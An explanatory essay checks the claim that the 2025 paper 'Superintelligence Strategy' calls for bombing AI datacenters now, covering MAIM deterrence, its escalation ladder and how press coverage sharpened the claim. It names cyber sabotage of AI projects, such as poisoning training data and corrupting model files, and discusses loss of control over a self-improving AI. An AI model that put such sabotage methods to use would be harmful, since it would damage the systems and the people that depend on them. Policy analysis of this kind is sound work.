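# The claim that "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for bombing AI datacenters now

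## What the paper proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is a policy paper about how states should deal with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its best-known idea is that rival states can deter one another from racing to build such a system by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, a condition the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The most extreme form of sabotage it discusses is missile strikes, and some readers have taken the paper as a call to bomb AI datacenters now.

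Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released "Superintelligence Strategy" on 5 March 2025, posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 7 March and revised it on 14 April. The paper has a short version for general readers and a longer "expert version". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran Scale AI, which he cofounded, when the paper came out. He has since become Meta's chief AI officer and leads its Superintelligence Labs, as Witman reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), so he now runs the kind of laboratory the paper is about.

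"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states pursue deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The dispute about bombing concerns only deterrence, in which states discourage one another from the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips, guard the files that contain trained models and press companies to add safeguards. Competitiveness means that states build up their own strength, for instance by making AI chips at home and bringing AI into their armed forces.

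### The argument for MAIM

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short statement published in TIME the week the paper was released, notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted roughly four years. Once the Soviet Union also had the bomb, the prospect of retaliation discouraged each side from striking first. MAD depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike.

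In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview for Lawfare, Hendrycks said that he uses the acronym MAIM largely as an allusion and that there are many differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. An important one here is that nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it happens, while the response under MAIM comes before the rival has finished and takes away what it was trying to build. A government holds back because it expects that it would spend a fortune on a project other states would never allow to work.

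"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it loses control, it endangers every country, including those that had no part in the project. If it keeps control, the system could strip its rivals of their defenses. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the examples of a missile shield good enough to cancel an adversary's second strike and AI that makes the oceans "transparent", so that nuclear submarines can no longer hide. That state might then have a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting dominance over all others. To feel safe, a rival would have to bet that a vast increase in intelligence will produce no such breakthrough, and Hendrycks doubts that governments would take that bet.

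This dilemma is the strongest part of the case because it does not depend on whether anyone can control superintelligence. Officials have reason to fear a rival's project whether they think control is easy or hopeless.

"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes from this that states will not wait for a rival to build superintelligence. A TIME article by the same writers describes a scenario in which China pulls ahead of the American labs and comes close to building a superintelligence that improves itself. It says the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese AI datacenters. It predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond in much the same way if an American project came equally close.

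Such threats are credible only if states can act on them, and "Superintelligence Strategy" claims that they can because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A frontier AI project needs an enormous amount of computing hardware, which is hard to hide. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that if a government built a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert, satellites would notice, and if it gathered up several hundred leading researchers, people would notice they were missing. Critics doubt that sabotage would work as well as the paper claims, and this is the step where technical facts could refute the argument.

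If the claim holds, any state able to bid for dominance should expect rivals to disable its attempt before it succeeds, and so has little reason to start. On this account, governments need to understand their position, but they do not need a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later restated the case in two parts in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They predict that capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, and they recommend stabilizing measures to turn that impulse into deterrence.

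### The target of the threat

This argument does not apply to most AI development. The paper's main example of what states should deter is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. Engineers who use AI to write code faster are not running one, since people still choose the direction and do part of the work.

"Superintelligence Strategy" illustrates the danger with a hypothetical developer that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then makes 10,000 copies of it. On a naive count, the copies would do the work of a million researchers working day and night. In the interview, Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200. The argument does not depend on the naive count. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a single year, and rival governments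 would have perhaps months to notice and respond.

Speed makes both sides of the dilemma worse. A process that moves too fast for people to follow is easier to lose control of, and Hendrycks points out that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think such a loss of control could happen. If the developer keeps control, even a small initial lead could grow until no rival can close it.

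When his interviewer suggested that an AI with expert knowledge of biological weapons might be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks disagreed. He thought such a system would worry superpowers mainly because terrorists might get hold of it, which gives the superpowers a reason to cooperate on containing it. He said some cyber capabilities might provoke sabotage, and AI that could find nuclear submarines would be more destabilizing still. He expects states to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones in the meantime, so the threat of sabotage would block only one route to dominance.

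### The escalation ladder

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to missiles. It arranges a state's options from mild to severe in an "escalation ladder", but denies that it is urging anyone to escalate.

1. Espionage comes first. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is. Nothing breaks at this stage, but every later step depends on it, since a government that cannot see a project cannot judge whether it is dangerous.
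2. Covert sabotage means secretly damaging the project so that it runs late or produces a disappointing system. The rival may never learn that anyone interfered.
3. An overt cyberattack disrupts the project openly. The rival will know that someone attacked it, so this step also sends a message. It is the response the authors chose for their American example in TIME.
4. A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as bombs or missiles, against a datacenter. The authors write that some leaders may contemplate this if the milder steps fail, and add that it is probably unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that examines MAIM as an alternative to an AI race, likewise describes kinetic attacks as the authors' last resort.
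5. Broader hostilities come at the top. Here a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or moves up the military ladders that nuclear powers already have.

The lower rungs have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "threat of sabotage" regime and treats MAIM as one version of it. It lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic work during the Second World War. These cases show that states sabotage weapons programs they fear. They are weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage deters, because in each case the target had gone ahead with its program and the saboteurs had to act.

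### Keeping the standoff stable

In a standoff built on threats of sabotage, a government might misread a minor intrusion as the start of a war, hit a harmless datacenter, or kill people who live near a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose measures to make such outcomes less likely while keeping the threat in place.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that rivals agree on an escalation ladder in advance, or at least make it known. If both sides understand which conduct will bring which response, a government hit by a limited attack has less reason to fear that something much worse will follow.

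"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes building the largest datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks traced the idea to nuclear planners' later practice of aiming missiles at military bases instead of populations, which they called city avoidance. He wants to keep Mutual Assured AI Malfunction from becoming what he called "mutually assured human destruction". Sabotaging a remote site would do less harm to civilians and put less pressure on the state that owned it to hit back hard.

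States would also need a way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. This is hard from the outside, because a datacenter that answers customers' questions and one that runs an intelligence recursion can contain the same chips. Espionage gives a partial answer, but "Superintelligence Strategy" favors inspection and argues that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand it from each other. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft fly over and observe their territory. The paper also describes a more speculative version, in which AI inspectors would read a project's code and report only whether it complied, so its owner would not have to hand over secrets.

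With a joint off-switch, participating states could shut down a project that broke the rules without having to attack it.

In TIME, the authors call on the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs, and to make clear that any destabilizing project will provoke retaliation. Hendrycks said in the interview that good cyber options make the deterrent credible without missiles, and he called kinetic strikes "pretty needless". He was also unenthusiastic about making American labs spy-proof against a superpower, which he said would take many years, damage the labs' competitiveness, and make the situation less stable. The last point follows from the logic of MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, so a project that rivals can't observe or disable would escape deterrence.

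### A pause, a Manhattan Project and the way out

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects simpler plans, including a voluntary moratorium in which developers or states would agree to stop development, either immediately or when their systems showed some hazardous ability. The paper argues that this would fail because armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to check, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret, and would continue itself.

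By November 2026, Hendrycks had changed his position on a pause and was calling for an indefinite halt to the biggest training runs, as Constantin reports in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold would be exempt. He said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years and the situation now called for "a more blunt intervention". This does not flatly contradict the 2025 paper, which rejected a voluntary pause, because Hendrycks was discussing one that politicians might impose. But the paper objected largely because rival states do not trust each other, and an American law would bind only those under US jurisdiction.

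The other rejected plan was an American "Manhattan Project", named after the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The government would gather chips and researchers in a single effort to reach superintelligence first, and could then dictate terms to everyone else. By the paper's own logic, this is the surest way to invite a maiming attack, because rivals would easily find the site and have strong reason to disable it. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and many would not get a security clearance, so a project that shut them out would lose much of its talent. Hendrycks added in the interview that the gap between the United States and China had narrowed, and that a plan to race ahead could no longer assume a comfortable lead.

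"Superintelligence Strategy" treats the standoff as temporary and leaves open the possibility of developing superintelligence later. MAIM would give states time to grow richer from ordinary AI, and relations between them might ease meanwhile. If humanity then chose to attempt an intelligence recursion, the paper recommends doing so slowly, with joint supervision by several states, a low tolerance for risk and a prior agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might drop their opposition under such conditions, but that this would come "much later on".

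## Checking the claim against the text

The claim that "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for bombing AI datacenters now has three parts: that the paper calls for attacks, that it calls for using bombs, and that it calls for doing so now. One of these could be true and the others false. The part about bombing is the easiest to check because the paper discusses bombing in only a few sentences.

### Bombing

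The abstract mentions physical attacks in passing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a destabilizing AI project is fairly easy to sabotage, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters". They conclude that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". The abstract presents strikes as something states can do and does not recommend them, but a reader who stops there will miss the reservations that come later.

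Section 4.1 comes closest to making a case for bombing. "Superintelligence Strategy" says there that if even open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling systems or a nearby power plant fail, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", arguing that it would be worse to let one actor risk dominating or destroying the world. The same sentence ends with "though kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary".

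That last clause seems to have been in the paper from the start, rather than added later to calm critics. A thread on the technology forum Hacker News, opened on 5 March 2025, the day the paper was released, quotes the passage with the clause included.

Section 4.2, on how to keep the standoff stable, includes "possible kinetic strikes" in the list of responses that AI powers should clarify to one another. It also recommends that states get better at cyberattacks "to avoid resorting to kinetic attacks". Hendrycks and colleagues write that states could use cyberattacks to poison a rival's training data, corrupt the files that hold a model, interfere with the software that handles faulty chips, or undermine cooling and power. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may not realize that anyone interfered. The authors count this as an advantage over bombs, since a hidden attack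 causes less diplomatic damage.

These passages present bombing as an outcome that better preparation would help states avoid, but they do not rule it out. "Likely unnecessary" is a prediction about how well the milder methods will work, and it could be wrong. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major datacenter campuses. If that is right, a government determined to stop a rival would soon run out of milder options, and *Superintelligence Strategy* does not tell it to stop there.

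The possibility of bombing also helps make the threat credible. When Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM in September 2025, they argued that sabotage is feasible partly because frontier datacenters are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, out of reach of "conventional kinetic attacks". The advice to build datacenters far from cities also makes most sense if someone might one day fire missiles at them. In the note that promoted the LessWrong post to the forum's curated selection, a sympathetic reader praised the paper for openly including "conventional ballistic escalation" in a sabotage strategy.

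### Advocacy

Hendrycks and colleagues answer "No" to Question 6 in the paper's appendix, which is whether they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities.

In the first arXiv version, which Hendrycks and colleagues submitted on 7 March 2025, the question is about "attacking or bombing" those facilities. The 14 April revision drops "or bombing", but this does not weaken the denial, because bombing a facility is one way of attacking it. The denial was public two days after the paper's release on 5 March, so it was not a retreat after weeks of criticism. It is less certain that the paper's website already included the question on the day of release.

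Alongside the denial, "Superintelligence Strategy" makes some aggressive recommendations. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spy on rival AI projects and to build a larger arsenal of cyberattacks that could disable them. A table of technical tasks includes "Prepare cyberattacks for AI datacenters", alongside adding location tracking to AI chips and designing military drones. They propose measuring progress by counting usable zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. In explaining why they reject a moratorium, they also say that treaties will fail without the threat of force.

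Preparing an attack is different from carrying it out. Governments keep missiles for decades without firing them, and a person can favor keeping them without favoring a war.

But cyberattacks fit this comparison badly. A missile can wait at home, whereas a government that wants to be able to disable a particular datacenter at short notice may have to break into the network beforehand and stay there. Espionage needs the same kind of access. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single zero-day in Slack, the workplace chat program, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. An engineer who discovers the intruder may be unable to tell whether it was there to read messages or to ruin the next training run. So some of what the paper recommends could look like the start of an attack to the targeted country, even if nobody ever orders any sabotage.

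"Superintelligence Strategy" also cannot be defended as only a prediction of what states will do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates a descriptive version of MAIM from a normative one and says that "Superintelligence Strategy" defended both. The descriptive version predicts that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because of Chinese sabotage or the threat of it. The normative version is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while that threat continues, and that well-meaning people should try to bring this about.

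The writer of the LessWrong curation note liked much of the paper but made a related complaint, that it kept presenting desired outcomes as "inevitable to happen", as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The authors' allies have not treated the paper as a forecast either. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi called it "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action". He was describing the whole strategy, including chip security and domestic manufacturing, so the statement is not evidence that anyone wants an attack. It does show that the fund wants policymakers to adopt the deterrence plan along with the rest.

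### Retaliation and preemption

The "No" in the appendix depends on the comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Strategists who defended MAD hoped the missiles would never be launched, so it would be unfair to say they advocated nuclear war. If MAIM works the same way, supporting the threat of sabotage is a way of trying to prevent sabotage.

Unlike MAD, MAIM does not threaten a response to an attack. A commenter in the Hacker News thread said the idea was closer to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, than to a promise to hit back at an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja later made a similar point, writing that MAD is built around nuclear retaliation, "whereas MAIM represents AI preemption", and that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". The original paper blurs this distinction in its conclusion, which refers to a "retaliatory response" even though the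 rival has only been building AI.

If deterrence fails under MAD, a country whose cities have been destroyed gains little by destroying the enemy's, so a person can support the threat and still dread its being carried out. But a government that carries out a MAIM threat may get what it wanted, because the rival's project stops. Anyone who thinks the threat is justified therefore has good reason to think an attack would be justified if a rival ignored the threat and went ahead.

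Hendrycks and Khoja accept this conclusion for at least one case. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI with full autonomy, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted". Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and colleagues had objected that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state bidding for total dominance is the one acting unilaterally, and its bid could itself count as an act of war. They add that if a rival kept hardening its project against sabotage and dismissed demands for transparency, other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps", which they do not specify.

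So Hendrycks, at least, would endorse attacking another country's AI project under some conditions, even if that country had not attacked first. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix's flat "No", unless the question there is only about what governments should do today. Schmidt and Wang did not sign the later essay, so the concession does not commit them.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not say in the essay that the attack should be a bombing, and "disruption" could mean corrupting a training run. But their example of preemption is "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", and they published the essay three months after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Efforts to stop that program had also included sanctions and Stuxnet, and they do not say which they mean, but a reader in September 2025 would naturally have thought of the bombing.

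"Superintelligence Strategy" also does not make attack the goal. By the paper's standard, MAIM would succeed if no state began an intelligence recursion and no state had to sabotage one. The paper predicts that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival, which would have to spend money protecting its project or might choose a less dangerous research method.

### Timing

The threat in "Superintelligence Strategy" is conditional. In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues say that rivals will respond to a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with sabotage. If no state makes such a bid, nothing in the paper calls for an attack. When they write that MAIM "already" describes the situation, they mean that the ability to sabotage exists and that states should expect rivals to use it if provoked.

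The wording of "Superintelligence Strategy" makes the timing less clear than it should be. In strategic writing, a preemptive attack responds to a threat that seems imminent, while a preventive attack responds to one that a state expects later. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", which, taken strictly, would allow a state to act long before a rival was close to superintelligence. In a later piece, Hendrycks and Khoja write instead of preemption and imminent threats, and they list preventive war among the dangers that MAIM is supposed to reduce. The later wording fits the rest of the argument better, because a government would gain nothing by holding back from dangerous AI development if other states sabotaged its ordinary AI development anyway.

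The clearest trigger is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from research in which AI only assists people. In March 2025 it was easy to say that nobody was running one, but by late 2026 that needs closer checking.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its AI agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

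This is well short of full autonomy. The agents failed at more than half of these tasks, each of which would take a person half a day at most. If a small project needed five such tasks in a row and the agents had a 46% chance of succeeding at each, they would complete all five about 2% of the time. This calculation is crude because agents can try again after a failure and their successes are probably not independent. The estimate also covers only tasks that someone gave the agents. In a recursion, the AIs would have to decide for themselves what was worth doing and work on it for months.

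OpenAI's plans are less reassuring. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could miss that target, and one automated researcher is not yet a fleet that designs its own successors. Still, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that most frontier AI companies were planning for a recursion. A foreign intelligence agency can read OpenAI's announcements, and it might suspect that the published figures leave out the most advanced work.

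That suspicion matters because a rival would decide whether to attack based on what it believes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states disrupt a project when they "perceive" an imminent threat, and a nervous government may perceive one early. According to a reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the journalist Robert Wright argued that on current projections a rational adversary of the United States should already be sabotaging American AI programs, and perhaps should have started a year earlier. This secondhand argument is an objection to the theory more than a reading of the paper, but it does point to a weakness. A state that expects to be too late if it waits for clear evidence has a reason to act before the evidence is clear, whatever the authors recommend.

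"Superintelligence Strategy" does call for preparation now, because espionage is useless if it starts after a recursion has begun, and a cyberattack can take a long time to set up. Hendrycks and Khoja regard this as routine. They write that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands "even in low-stakes situations".

### Verdict

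The claim is wrong about bombing. "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions it as a last resort that its authors expect to be unnecessary, although it remains part of the threat a rival would have to consider.

The claim is partly right about what the paper advocates. "Superintelligence Strategy" advocates threatening and preparing to attack AI projects, but it does not advocate attacking the ones that countries are running today. Hendrycks has since said that an attack would be warranted against a full intelligence recursion.

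"Superintelligence Strategy" calls for preparations to begin now, but the claim is wrong that it calls for attacks now. By OpenAI's own estimate of what its agents could do, the company had not reached the paper's trigger for an attack by late 2026, though it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

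## Where the stronger reading comes from

None of the articles and posts described below makes the full claim that "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for bombing AI datacenters now, though someone may have made it elsewhere. Several writers made the weaker claim that the paper foresees attacks on datacenters, and one thought it treated a "Hot War" as normal. The bluntest talk of bombing isn't about the paper and comes from a TED talk by one of the paper's authors, a 2023 magazine article by someone else, and coverage of a think-tank report published in August 2026.

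### The first coverage

The trade publication DatacenterDynamics came closest to making the claim. Its article on the paper opens with a possible future in which AI training datacenters "could be blown up by foreign nations". It later quotes the whole passage on kinetic attacks, including the clause that describes them as "likely unnecessary".

A later paraphrase is more misleading. The article says that "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends "first trying the cyber route" for anyone "looking to damage other nations' efforts". The paper recommends better cyberattacks to keep deterrence stable, but the article makes this sound like advice to someone who has already decided to attack.

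Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* emphasized cyberattacks, which it presented as something the United States should develop to disable threatening AI projects. It mentioned physical attacks only as something a country like China might do if the United States started a Manhattan Project for AI. In that account, the paper warns Americans that their own datacenters could be bombed.

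Some early coverage erred in the opposite direction by leaving out bombing. The day after the paper's release, Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, quoted the phrase "preventive sabotage" but did not mention strikes. The article's opening summary describes a strategy of "deterrence, transparency, and international cooperation", so anyone who relied on it would not expect the paper to discuss missiles.

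Oscar Delaney's later article for IAPS gives a firmer forecast than these reports. In his summary, "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that countries "will forcibly prevent rivals from racing" to superintelligence, using cyberattacks "or even kinetic strikes". His summary is fair on sabotage, but the paper is more tentative about strikes.

### Two readings on LessWrong

A LessWrong post quotes the paper's list of possible attacks, which runs from espionage to kinetic attacks, next to its statement that MAIM is the default regime. The writer concludes that the paper is calling a violent "Hot War" the normal state of affairs. By contrast, the writer calls a moratorium a peaceful "Cold War" solution, and asks why such prominent authors dismiss it as "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

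These labels are confusing. During the Cold War, the superpowers aimed missiles at each other but did not fire them. MAIM, as "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes it, is much closer to that standoff than to a treaty that halts development. The paper lists what states could do to a rival's project, but the post presents that list as a description of a war already under way.

Still, the post shows how a reader can reach the stronger reading without being careless. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes an alarming situation, calls it the default, rejects the most obviously peaceful alternative, and then recommends more cyberattack capability to make the situation stable. The post's writer had also watched Hendrycks discuss the paper with Robert Wright on the Nonzero podcast, where Hendrycks said he didn't view it as "very hawkish". The writer was no clearer afterwards about what Hendrycks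 was advocating, and ends the post by asking other readers to point out mistakes.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, separated two claims that the "Hot War" post conflates. The first is that a crude form of MAIM already exists, because big AI projects are easy to find and sabotage. The second is that states would be wise to build a better version of MAIM on purpose.

The first claim could be true even if everyone regretted it. The second is advice, mostly to add limits such as inspections. A person could accept both and still hope that nobody attacks a datacenter.

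Mowshowitz doubted that the standoff would be stable, but he did not claim that "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for strikes. Of the technical tasks the paper recommends, the only one he singled out as "not obviously a net positive idea" was preparing cyberattacks on datacenters. He presumed that governments were already preparing them in secret.

### Schmidt's TED talk

The phrase "Bomb your data center" comes from Eric Schmidt's 2025 TED talk, an onstage interview with Bilawal Sidhu. In Coconote's transcript of the talk, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt says it while playing a villain.

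Schmidt asked Sidhu to imagine that they were rivals on the same path to superintelligence. Sidhu was the good guy, six months ahead, and Schmidt called himself "Mr. Evil". Schmidt argued that a six-month lead would be decisive, because a company with a million AI programmers would improve faster and faster and he would never catch up. The winner, he said, would then have the tools to destroy him.

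Mr. Evil therefore tries to steal Sidhu's code and then to send in spies, but Sidhu has protected himself against both. Next he tries to tamper with Sidhu's model to get a day ahead, but Sidhu is "so good, I can't do that". He gets to "Bomb your data center" only after all three attempts fail.

Schmidt's story roughly follows the paper's escalation ladder, told from the point of view of the state that is losing. He leaves out the open cyberattack, so the story jumps from secret tampering to bombs, which makes bombing look more likely than it does in the paper. He does not mention MAIM or "Superintelligence Strategy" when he tells it.

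Then he stepped partly out of character. He asked whether the audience thought he was insane, said that such conversations were already taking place "around nuclear opponents", and added, "There are legitimate people saying the only solution to this problem is preemption." He did not name these people or say whether he agreed with them. But calling them "legitimate" makes preemption sound respectable, and this part of the talk best supports a hawkish reading.

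But moments later he said that foreign policy people "have not thought about this". He also said that the danger was "probably five years" away and that "we have time" for a conversation, which someone who wanted bombing to begin now would not say. Later in the interview he recalled Henry Kissinger's view that war with China would most likely start by accident, and said he worried about a series of steps leading to a "horrific global outcome".

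Zero Hedge's article of 26 May 2025 began its headline with "Bomb Data Center", though the rest of the headline calls those words a warning and the article calls the scenario hypothetical. The article's long quotation from the talk omits "And you're so good, I can't do that" without marking the cut. That line explains why Mr. Evil turns to bombs. Without it, he goes straight from tampering with a model to bombing the building, as if the two were equally natural choices.

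Zero Hedge also presented Schmidt as confirming that foreign policy and military circles were already discussing preemptive strikes on datacenters. Schmidt had said that conversations were occurring, but not who was having them, and the article had just reported his view that policymakers lacked a framework for such risks. It then used the supposed confirmation to argue for President Trump's missile shield.

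Schmidt told the story again that June at a Washington technology fair run by a nonprofit he chairs. Goldman (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* that the lagging side "would have to consider bombing their opponent's data centers". That side was about six months behind the United States, so the scenario again has someone else bombing American data centers.

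Goldman then linked the story to the doctrine of "Mutual AI Malfunction" and traced both to a 2021 book by Schmidt, Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, though the doctrine dates from the 2025 paper. The mistake is minor, but the article shows how readers can confuse the talk with the paper. Because Schmidt both promotes the doctrine and tells a story about bombing, a reader may take the story as a summary of the doctrine.

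### Yudkowsky's treaty

In a March 2023 article for TIME, two years before "Superintelligence Strategy", Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended that governments be ready to bomb datacenters. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called for an international ban on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement started building a prohibited computing cluster, he wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

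Yudkowsky did recommend airstrikes, but only to enforce an international agreement that did not exist in 2023, so he was not calling for the datacenters of that time to be bombed. His condition for an attack also differs from the paper's. He wanted to stop dangerous training everywhere, including in the countries that signed the agreement, while "Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a moratorium and would let most AI development continue.

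Yudkowsky thought a ban would be worthless unless its members were willing to use force to uphold it, and "Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that treaties need a threat behind them. Someone who remembered his line about airstrikes could easily think that a paper about sabotaging AI projects was repeating it.

### The Stokes report

Jacob Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match humans on a wide variety of tasks. This is a lower bar than superintelligence.

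Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what that would do to the rivalry between the United States and China. "Superintelligence Strategy" treats the winner's dominance as more certain than he does. He writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". His recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of progress toward AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. The recommendation most relevant to bombing is an exercise in which officials would work through when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The executive summary and its list of recommendations do not mention strikes.

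The South China Morning Post reported that Stokes wants the US government to consider striking Chinese datacenters if China reaches AGI first, or preventively if it is close. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) has the same headline. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

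In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, the French site Developpez quotes Stokes in translation as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

Stokes recommends that the government include strikes in its planning. That goes further than describing a risk, and critics had reason to be alarmed, since governments make such plans so that they can use them. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that striking datacenters over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". Bombing a datacenter was also less hypothetical by then, because Iranian drones had hit Amazon datacenters in the Gulf that March, as The Intercept (2026) reported.

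Headline writers soon began dropping the word "consider". On 4 September the Chinese news site Guancha reported in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese datacenters. The same day, Wilkins (2026) kept "consider" in the headline of *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but opened by describing the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". A week later the German site WinFuture reported in *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), or "crazy proposal", that the United States should bomb China's AGI datacenters, according to an expert. Collins (2026) attributed the instruction directly to the former official in the headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

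Wilkins also joined two remarks that Stokes seems to have made in different places. After a sentence about bombing crossing "a major threshold" in relations with China, the article quotes him on the importance of thinking through "the particulars of that". According to the South China Morning Post, he made the second remark at the event while talking about the intelligence that agencies would need. In the article, he sounds as if he was working out the details of a bombing campaign.

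The OECD, an intergovernmental body, has an entry in its database of AI incidents titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. The entry could give the stronger version authority it doesn't deserve. An AI system wrote its summary, and it carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The summary describes the recommendation as "widely criticized as reckless", though the only critic in the South China Morning Post's story is Hartung.

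The Taiwanese broadcaster SET News, in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, reported that Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, had reacted by warning that China would answer a strike on its datacenters by firing missiles at the American mainland. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government.

### Sorting the statements

These statements differ in who would act, what would trigger the action, what means the actor would use, and whether the speaker is predicting or advising it.

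| Statement | Who would act | Trigger | Means | Forecast or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Rivals of a state seeking AI dominance | Mainly an intelligence recursion | Sabotage, with bombing as a last resort | Forecasts sabotage; advises preparing and threatening it |
| Schmidt's TED talk | The state that is behind | A rival about to reach superintelligence | Theft, spying, tampering, then bombing | Hypothetical forecast |
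| Yudkowsky's TIME article | Members of an international ban | A prohibited computing cluster | Airstrike | Advice |
| The CNAS report and event | The United States | China close to AGI, or first to reach it | Diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or strikes | Advice to plan |
| Hu Xijin's warning | China | An American strike on Chinese datacenters | Missiles | Threat |

The headline on the article by Collins has the right country, target and weapon, and its only error is to present advice to plan as advice to attack. The claim about "Superintelligence Strategy" contains the same error and also omits the trigger, since a call to bomb datacenters "now" would apply whether or not anyone had started an intelligence recursion.

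## Would the threat prevent attacks or provoke them?

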